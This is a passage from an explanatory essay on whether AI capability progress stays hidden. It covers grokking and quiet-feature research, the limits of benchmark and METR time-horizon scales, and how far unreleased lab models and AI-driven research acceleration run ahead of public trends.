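Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled but the error is only 0.2 points below chance. Barak and colleagues tested their trained networks on 8,192 examples, which gives a sampling error of about 0.55 points, so a test of that size would miss the improvement.

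During the plateau, gradient descent still lowers the exact loss, which is the average over all possible examples, but too slowly for the drop to stand out from the noise. The progress is easier to see in the weights. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance grew gradually during the plateau and could be used to tell the parity runs from runs on random answers.

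A plateau isn't inevitable, even on this task. For two of the 15 types, both wide networks with an unusual activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output), error fell steadily from the start.

### Grokking

On sparse parity, the network does badly on everything until it suddenly does well. More strangely, a network can answer its training examples perfectly but fail on all others for a very long time. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this pattern in *Grokking* (2022), using a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. They trained it on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 97 becomes 0 and 98 becomes 1.

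The network trained on half of all possible problems and solved them almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to master them. Loss on these unseen problems was misleading because it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

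In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly, but generalised to the rest only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it adds numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle.

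Take 100 + 50, which is 150 and wraps around to 37. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly spaced around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 100 is then at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine. This gives it the sine and cosine of 477.9 degrees, which is the same position as 117.9 degrees, so the wrapping around takes care of itself. For every possible answer, the network then computes the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 for 37, which sits at 117.9 degrees, and lower for everything else.

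But with a spacing of 3.19 degrees, the wrong answer 38 would still score 0.998. The network instead uses five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2. These five multiples are the network's key frequencies. Removing them from its output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others cut the loss by 70%.

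Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could go back and measure two losses throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output, which shows how well the circular mechanism works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It shows how well the network does from memory, because a memorised solution is spread over all frequencies and still works without the five key ones. The two measures divide training into three phases.

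| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Training loss and test loss both stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network switched from memorising answers to computing them by rotation. This general mechanism was in place before the test loss dropped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the remaining delay to interference from the memorised solution, which still adds noise to the answers for unseen pairs.

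Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes that noise during cleanup. The circular mechanism solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the shrinking gradually removes the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay, so it isn't always necessary.

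These measures are seriously limited as a way to detect abilities early, because both depend on key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. Someone watching at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to check or, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, when the test loss would drop.

Modular multiplication shows how easily a researcher could overlook a mechanism. When researchers applied the same frequency analysis to networks that had learned to multiply, they found a jumble of frequencies, and the algorithm seemed less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the wrong method of analysis. When the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base, so multiplying numbers is the same as adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which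 wraps around to 5. Analysing the exponents instead of the numbers leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network is doing addition. A monitor designed for the addition network would have found no clear structure in the multiplication network, even after that network had mastered the task.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how networks trained with different settings can learn different circuits for the same task, modular addition.

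A measure that does not require knowing the algorithm would avoid this problem. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) proposed measuring synergy, the information that groups of neurons carry jointly but not individually, in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*. In small networks learning addition modulo 97, synergy peaked early in the runs that later grokked. Clauw and colleagues describe this as preliminary. In some runs, the high-synergy neurons performed little better on their own than the rest.

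### Quiet features

The measures for parity and modular addition show a network's weights moving toward a solution, but they don't show the network computing a recognisable intermediate result, such as a carried digit, before it can do the whole task. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such results directly.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* describes transformers trained on ten textbook problems. Three involve binary numbers, including addition and multiplication. Five concern graphs, sets of points joined by links, and the last two involve finding the best selection from a sequence. The paper's 2026 conference version reports 18,544 training runs, with compute budgets mostly between 10^9 and 10^15 arithmetic operations. No network saw the same example twice, so memorisation, which explains the delay in grokking, cannot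 explain a delay here.

For six of the ten tasks, the best loss at each compute budget hardly improved over a wide range of budgets and then fell steeply. Before the drop, the loss was nearly flat in four of these tasks and falling slowly in the other two, multiplication and breadth-first search. The other four tasks, all on graphs, showed no clear break in the main comparison, although some did when Naidu and colleagues held model size fixed.

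Naidu and colleagues then trained linear probes to recover intermediate results from the networks' activations. For addition, the main target was the carry bit, the 1 that moves to the next column when two 1s add up to 10 in binary. For breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting point, it was the queue, the list of points found but not yet visited. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples and scored it on 1,000 new ones. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure on networks with random weights.

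The probes could recover carry bits and queues while the task loss was still stagnant or falling slowly, both across runs with different budgets and within a single run. Naidu and colleagues call such intermediate results "quiet features". They call those that emerge only during or after the drop in loss "loud features". One example is the running maximum in the task of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum.

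In binary addition, a network that has the right carry bit but doesn't yet combine it with both input bits will predict the output bit no better than chance. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three bits (the two input bits and the carry) are 1. Binary addition is therefore a sparse parity problem at every position. Naidu and colleagues make the general point that these tasks are all-or-nothing, so a network with only some of the subroutines still makes errors.

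To test whether the networks used these features, Naidu and colleagues made the smallest change to the activations that left the probe completely undecided, and measured how much the networks' answers got worse. For comparison, they removed a random direction from the activations in the same way. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the accuracy lost relative to the random removal.

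| Task | Feature removed | Normal loss | Loss without feature | Loss after random removal | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10^−10 | 3.1 × 10^−2 | 7.8 × 10^−10 | 41.2 |
| Addition, 16 bits | First operand | 7.5 × 10^−10 | 7.5 × 10^−10 | 8.5 × 10^−10 | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | First operand | 1.5 × 10^−10 | 7.9 × 10^−1 | 3.5 × 10^−5 | 92.7 |
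| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 1.2 × 10^−2 | 6.6 × 10^−2 | 1.2 × 10^−2 | 20.3 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 1.1 × 10^−3 | 1.3 × 10^−1 | 4.6 × 10^−3 | 43.6 |

The network depends on the carry to do 16-bit addition. Removing the direction that represents the carry multiplied the loss by about 40 million, while removing a random direction raised it by 4%.

Removing the first operand, the next bit of the first number, had no effect on 16-bit addition or multiplication, but it was disastrous for 32-bit addition. Perhaps the 16-bit networks could still get that bit from the input, which also contains it.

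However, many quiet features became harder to detect after the drop in loss. Naidu and colleagues first wrote that these features disappear. The later version is more cautious, because the probes still did better than the random baseline, which suggests the features had only faded. The networks with the largest budgets may represent the same information in another form, but nobody has checked. For anyone monitoring a model over time, a fading signal could mean either that the network had lost the ability or that it had already learned it fully.

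The removal test was run on a network with a loss of 7.5 × 10^−10, which had already learned addition. It therefore shows that the finished network depends on the carry, but not that the earlier version of the carry, which formed before the score moved, helped produce the ability.

Gopalani and Hu (2025) come closer to showing this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, because they intervened during training. Their small transformer had to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. Its attention component had to learn which inputs to use for each answer. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct inputs rose noticeably. The network solved the task sooner when Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those inputs by ten from the start, and took much longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2. In this case, the hidden change in attention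 helps determine when the ability arrives.

### Would a model trained on text hide as much?

These experiments show that a network can build essential parts of a mechanism, or nearly all of it, while the usual measures stay flat. They do not show how common such hidden progress is in large models trained on varied text, and there are reasons to expect less of it there.

Grokking seems to need special conditions. Power and colleagues found that with more training data, performance on unseen problems lags less behind performance on seen ones. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, enough data closed this gap completely, though both losses still fell sharply after a delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They trace it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall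 size of the weights. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes an attempt to skip the long memorisation phase by building networks with less freedom to memorise. If the delay depends on such choices, it is not a general feature of learning. Pretraining also uses so much text that most of it is used only once or a few times, which leaves less room for long memorisation.

The plateaus in sparse parity and in Naidu and colleagues' tasks are harder to dismiss, because those networks kept seeing new examples. But the researchers chose tasks with no partial credit, whereas predicting ordinary text offers plenty. A carry bit is useful only for arithmetic, but a model that learns to follow what code does will predict better in millions of places, long before it can find a security flaw, so that part of the ability would show up in the loss. The ability to find flaws could still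 appear suddenly, when the model first combines skills whose progress was already visible.

The choice of score also hides some progress. Gopalani and Hu's network got the first number of each answer right early on, because it only had to copy that number. The average score over all 16 numbers hardly showed this, but a separate score for each position would have.

Plateaus seem to become more common as tasks get harder. On the task of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, Naidu and colleagues found a sharp transition only when lists had more than 16 numbers. On sparse parity, the number of training steps needed rises steeply with the number of relevant values. If language models follow the same pattern, the abilities that need the most parts at once would be the best hidden.

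The smooth loss curves of large models don't settle the question, because a smooth average could be the sum of many abrupt transitions that happen at different times, as Naidu and colleagues point out. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.00002 nats. At the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, the loss of OpenAI's models falls by that much in little more than an hour. So the ability's arrival would barely show in the average, let alone the preparation for it. Barak and colleagues say it is unknown to what extent language and programming tasks contain parity-like problems, and Naidu and colleagues also leave natural language as an open question. Researchers have to examine checkpoints of language models to answer it.

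## The view that no score measures capability on a dependable scale

Some critics think no score measures capability on a dependable scale. In their view, this problem is separate from both senses in which progress can be hidden, because it would remain whatever happened inside the network and even if companies released every model they had. Everyone can see that the scores have changed, but nobody can tell how much ability has changed.

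Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no interval scale, which is a scale where each unit is the same size throughout. Celsius is an interval scale. One more degree is the same increase at 5 degrees as at 50, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than before. Lewis argues that asking whether AI progress is speeding up requires the same kind of scale.

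People use a score to infer the skill that the test samples, and then use that skill to infer the broader ability they care about. Both inferences need to be only roughly right to rank two models, but almost exact to work out how much better one model is. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it doesn't follow that the first pupil is 50% better.

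### Benchmark scores, Elo ratings and the Epoch index

Suppose a maths test has eight school questions and two research problems. A model that improves from four right answers to eight has mastered the rest of school maths. One that improves from eight to ten gains half as many points but has started to do original mathematics. The value of a point also depends on the job. An autopilot is useless until it is almost perfect, whereas a system that makes a scientific breakthrough on one attempt in a hundred could be enormously valuable.

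Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid part of this problem. They summarise who beats whom, and researchers can apply them to AI models by, for example, asking users which of two answers they prefer. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and an 800-point lead means 100-to-1 odds, whoever the players are. These units are equal, but they measure the odds of winning. A model that wins 999 coding contests out of 1,000 against a rival leads by about 1,200 points. It may make only slightly fewer mistakes than the rival, and its lead doesn't mean it writes software a thousand times better.

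The Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated much like an Elo rating, with benchmarks as the opponents. Its units depend on the exact shape of Epoch's S-curve. On that curve, going from 97% to 99.9% on a benchmark takes 1.7 times as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 88%. On another common S-curve, based on the normal distribution, the two gains take about the same increase in ability.

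Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor flaw because the broad shape of the index survives it. The larger worry is that benchmarks and models develop together. Epoch's method assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Researchers also design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and most of the new ones test maths, coding or multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Changes in the tests may therefore explain part of the faster growth that Epoch found from 2024 onward.

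Lewis suspects a similar flaw in METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up in the same year and so looks like independent confirmation. The shortest tasks in METR's set are single actions, and the longer ones are chains of actions. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks rises by five points, while its score on twenty-step tasks rises from 12% to 36%. Steady progress would then appear to speed up as models moved from single actions to chains. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. The explanation also can't account for the faster growth in time horizons in 2026, because the leading models had moved past the short tasks by then.

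Forecasters can accept much of this view and still predict scores. To predict next year's score on an index, they need a trend that has been straight on that index, even if its points don't represent equal amounts of anything. A company that ties a safeguard to a score needs to know only which abilities come with that score. But forecasters who accept the view can't justify claims about how fast AI is improving in general, or assume that the next ten points will bring as much improvement as the last ten.

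### A test of METR's scale

Time horizons give odd results when taken literally as a scale of capability, even though minutes are real units. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The 426-minute gain from a single version upgrade would count as more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The usual chart avoids this with a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts the same. But that too is an assumption, namely that doubling the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount at every length. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested it on METR's public data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight-line fit of log-odds against the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces joined end to end:

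log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the model's ability and f is the spline, which can bend freely but never turn downward. All 26 models share the same β and f, so f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR had tried splines before, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and these predicted no better than straight lines.

A second version of the analysis lets single tasks, and families of similar tasks, be harder or easier than their length suggests. It also accounts for the tendency of one model's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks.

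Nguyen and Fithian fitted both versions to four fifths of the task families, predicted the results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every family had served as a test. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, but for most individual models the improvement was within the margin of error.

The spline is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. That makes raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

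The same analysis also gives good support for the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability α directly, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points nearly matched METR's own (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track something regular, at least on METR's tasks, even if minutes are the wrong label for it in places.

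Today's leading models are well past the flat stretch, but there could be another one ahead. If tasks of 30 to 300 hours were about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon sharply. If difficulty rose steeply in that range, the horizon would stall while ability kept growing. Forecasts of month-long horizons assume that neither will happen, and there is little data to check this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January set have lengths based on timing people, while the rest have estimated lengths.

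### When a test is nearly solved

A test becomes less informative as models approach a perfect score, which is called saturation. The table shows this for an imaginary test of 100 equally hard tasks, using Epoch's S-curve with a slope of 1. Ability is measured relative to the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with an ability of 0 passes half of them.

| Tasks passed | Estimated ability | 95% interval |
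|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 90 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| 98 | 3.9 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| 100 | No finite estimate | 3.3 to infinity |

At 98 passes, the estimate depends on two failures. One fewer failure would raise it from 3.9 to 4.6, whereas going from 50 passes to 51 would raise it by only 0.04. If two of the tasks are faulty, even a perfect model would score 98. At 100 passes, the test sets a lower limit on ability but no upper limit, because every stronger model would get the same result.

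In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that these tasks could not provide an upper bound. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic. When its test is saturated, an outside evaluator has to rely more on the company whose model it is evaluating.

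The obvious remedy is to use harder tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the intervals for recent models became much narrower. But calibrating long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours, and at the current pace of progress the tasks would have to be ten times as long a year later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in METR's November update are estimates.

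### Work that is hard to score

Longer tasks don't help measure performance on work that a computer can't check, so for their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use. No model's design was useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar."

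Those grades can be ranked, but the gaps between them have no defined size, so a forecaster can't extend a line from "clearly below" through "borderline above" to predict when models will design evaluations as well as METR's best researchers. There are also only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

METR's evaluations of single models suggest a similar split between checkable work and judgment. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Epoch AI cautions that the measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover programming and maths. To combine checkable work and judgment in one score,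 someone has to decide how much each should count, and there is no natural way to set those weights.

### Horizons compared with work inside companies

Another way to check a scale is to compare it with ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) does this with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam, an author and investor, converted models' scores on Epoch's index into METR time horizons, then compared these with the length of task that models complete with 80% success inside the two companies. The table shows how many times longer the projected horizons were than those task lengths.

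| Projected horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the same model's index score | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Converted from the frontier of the index on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The horizons inside the companies are short. Faisal gives them as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

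Google's data come from its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, although AI now does some parts of the work. OpenAI's data come from the November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the instalment reports that agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, which looks much better than 16 minutes.

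The two figures are compatible, because a model can do many long tasks and still be unreliable on short ones. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for Opus 4.6, a model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes has a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours. It would complete 48% of three-hour tasks and about a fifth of tasks that take three working days. This is consistent with the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company announced an automated "research intern" whose tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

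At 50% success, the horizon inside OpenAI is therefore roughly a tenth of the 27 hours METR reports for the best public models. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap is still large, although much smaller than Naam's ratios suggest.

### How much of Naam's comparison survives

One of Naam's three objections is that Epoch's index might be the wrong starting point. Converting it into hours combines the errors of two scales. For 1 September, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. METR's tests in November found a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, and its 80% horizons have typically been about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. Much of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps therefore seems to come from the conversion.

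Another objection is that some of the tasks employees delegate are impossible, perhaps because the idea doesn't work or the instructions leave out something essential. Impossible tasks shorten the measured horizon much more at 80% success than at 50%. If 10% of tasks are impossible at every length, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of three when the slope is 0.6. If 15% are impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of ten and the 50% horizon by only 1.8. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the ratios of 33 and 41, but not the tenfold gap at 50%.

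The third is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data, because Anthropic has published less detail about its internal use. But at the current pace measured by METR, a tenfold difference in horizon takes a year to build up, and the public models have been much closer than that. In June, OpenAI's best model scored well within the error margin of Anthropic's best.

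Differences in how well people know the code could explain the whole tenfold gap. METR mostly times people who are new to a task, while a company's researchers know their own code. On maintenance tasks from METR's own codebase, its staff were about ten times faster than outsiders. If OpenAI's figures refer to the time its own researchers would need, a task it rates at 2.7 hours might take one of METR's outside testers 27 hours.

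So the ratios of 33 and 41 are weak evidence about whether METR's trend is wrong. They do show that a model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily take over 27 hours of an employee's work, even half the time.

Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing, would be more damaging, because a constant gap doesn't change the growth rate. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. At METR's pace, horizons would have lengthened by a factor of only 2.2 between June and October. For the gap to triple, either the horizon inside OpenAI shrank or the projection rose faster than METR's trend. The delegated tasks may also have changed. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work, and if researchers delegate harder tasks as models improve, the measured horizon can stay flat while the models get better. A few months of data aren't enough to distinguish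 between these explanations.

### Errors in both directions

The scale can understate progress, though people often cite doubts about it as a reason to expect slower progress. A saturated test can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds it. Practical effects can also grow faster than scores. Some programmers told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, yet time horizons up to Opus 4.5 stayed on trend.

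Lewis recommends replacing general questions about capability with concrete ones where possible. For cybersecurity, one could track incidents, insurance premiums and newly reported software flaws, along with tests of hacking ability. These are easier to interpret than an index, but incidents and premiums change only once people are using an ability, which is too late for anyone who needs to prepare safeguards.

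## The view that the main blind spot is models companies have not released

Other people use "hidden" in the second sense, to mean hidden inside the company. They worry more about models that developers keep from the public than about capabilities that developers have failed to detect. The measures may work well enough, but outsiders can apply them only to models they can access. The latest point on a public chart therefore shows the best model that a company was willing to release, and its staff may already be working with a better one.

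The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, even says that one can see AI progress speeding up only by counting internal models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so one needs evidence from within the companies.

### Three delays

Companies usually spend some time testing a model and adding safeguards after they finish training it and before they release it. They keep some models for internal use, and these never appear in public trends.

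Outsiders then need time to measure what the company has released, and much longer if their tests are too easy. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Kinniment and colleagues published results on harder tasks in November, seven months after the announcement.

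The remaining delay is between when a company first uses a model in its own research and when that use affects later models. Researchers have to learn what the new model is good for, and the next training run takes time. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in scores.

These delays add up. Suppose a company's staff get a new model in January, and it helps them build a successor that finishes training in June. The company releases the successor in August, and outsiders measure it in September. The public trend then starts to bend eight months after the staff got the first model.

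### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at such a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

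METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics, data on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. It worked from Anthropic's records of how they had performed.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

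| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Because of this problem of scale, the public scores alone can't rule out either a speed-up of 1.1 times, which would hardly matter, or one of 2.9 times, which would be enormous.

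METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly for a time before late 2025, which would make its later growth look faster.

As for the cause, METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with each other. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training,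 though some researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

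### Why the slope itself could change

Anyone who extends a straight line assumes the pace will stay the same. If models help build their successors, the pace depends on how good the models already are.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model that is ten index points better, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next ten points by a quarter. The table compares the company's progress with a forecast that extends its first-year pace. The last column shows how far the public trend would lag behind the company's actual progress if it always released its models two months late.

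| Months from the start | Points gained | Straight-line forecast | Points hidden by a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 21 | 20 | 17.5 | 2.2 |
| 28 | 30 | 23 | 3.0 |
| 33 | 40 | 27 | 4.0 |
| 37 | 50 | 30.5 | 5.3 |

After three years the forecast is almost 20 points too low. The release delay also hides three times as much progress as it did at first, although the delay hasn't lengthened. But the example can't continue forever, because it would produce infinitely many models within 48 months. Something has to slow the process before then, and the forecaster needs to know what will slow it and when.

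*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

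Cotra first estimates how much faster researchers must have become. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With the same compute, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster discovery also uses up the easier ideas sooner, Cotra estimates that it would take perhaps ten times as much labour today.

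The same reasoning gives a forecaster some grounds for caution. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old rate. If that help stopped growing, progress would slow back down.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of the pace without a compute shortage means that experiments are not yet a severe bottleneck, though they could become one later. Some methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, which faster researchers can't make cheaper.

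In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute researchers use to test ideas. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more of this compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling both inputs makes progress three times as fast, but tripling labour alone makes it only 1.8 times as fast. Counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

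This argument is based on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the figures that could confirm it aren't public. If it is right, further acceleration would depend on how quickly companies can get chips, and progress would compound more slowly than in the table above.

### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

By the available figures, unreleased models are not very far ahead of public ones. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an internal-only model called Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress. On METR's chart, dprkay found two unreleased models 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace of 29 points a year.

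Mowshowitz suspects that 1.5 points is too low for Model 2, because Anthropic may not have given an internal research model a full set of general skills. If so, the index underrates the kind of model that matters most for speeding up research.

Gaps of this size are within the margin of error for a single model on Epoch's index, which is about three points. Public scores also showed much of the acceleration already. By Epoch's scores, Anthropic's public models have improved about 1.7 times as fast since September 2025 as they did before. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's latest internal models raised that estimate to about 1.9. So Wildeford's claim that only internal models reveal the acceleration is too strong.

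The newer internal models make it less plausible that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then continued at the old pace. One could still argue that from the public models alone. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well, so a jump isn't ruled out. On Anthropic's scale, the old pace would add about 15 points over the next year, the slope after dprkay's jump about 25, and METR's main estimate 29.

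Short release gaps would not have helped forecasters much who ignored what was happening inside the companies. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What companies disclosed, and what they kept back

Outsiders learned a good deal in the autumn of 2026. In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves that included internal models, and OpenAI and Google released data on how their staff use AI.

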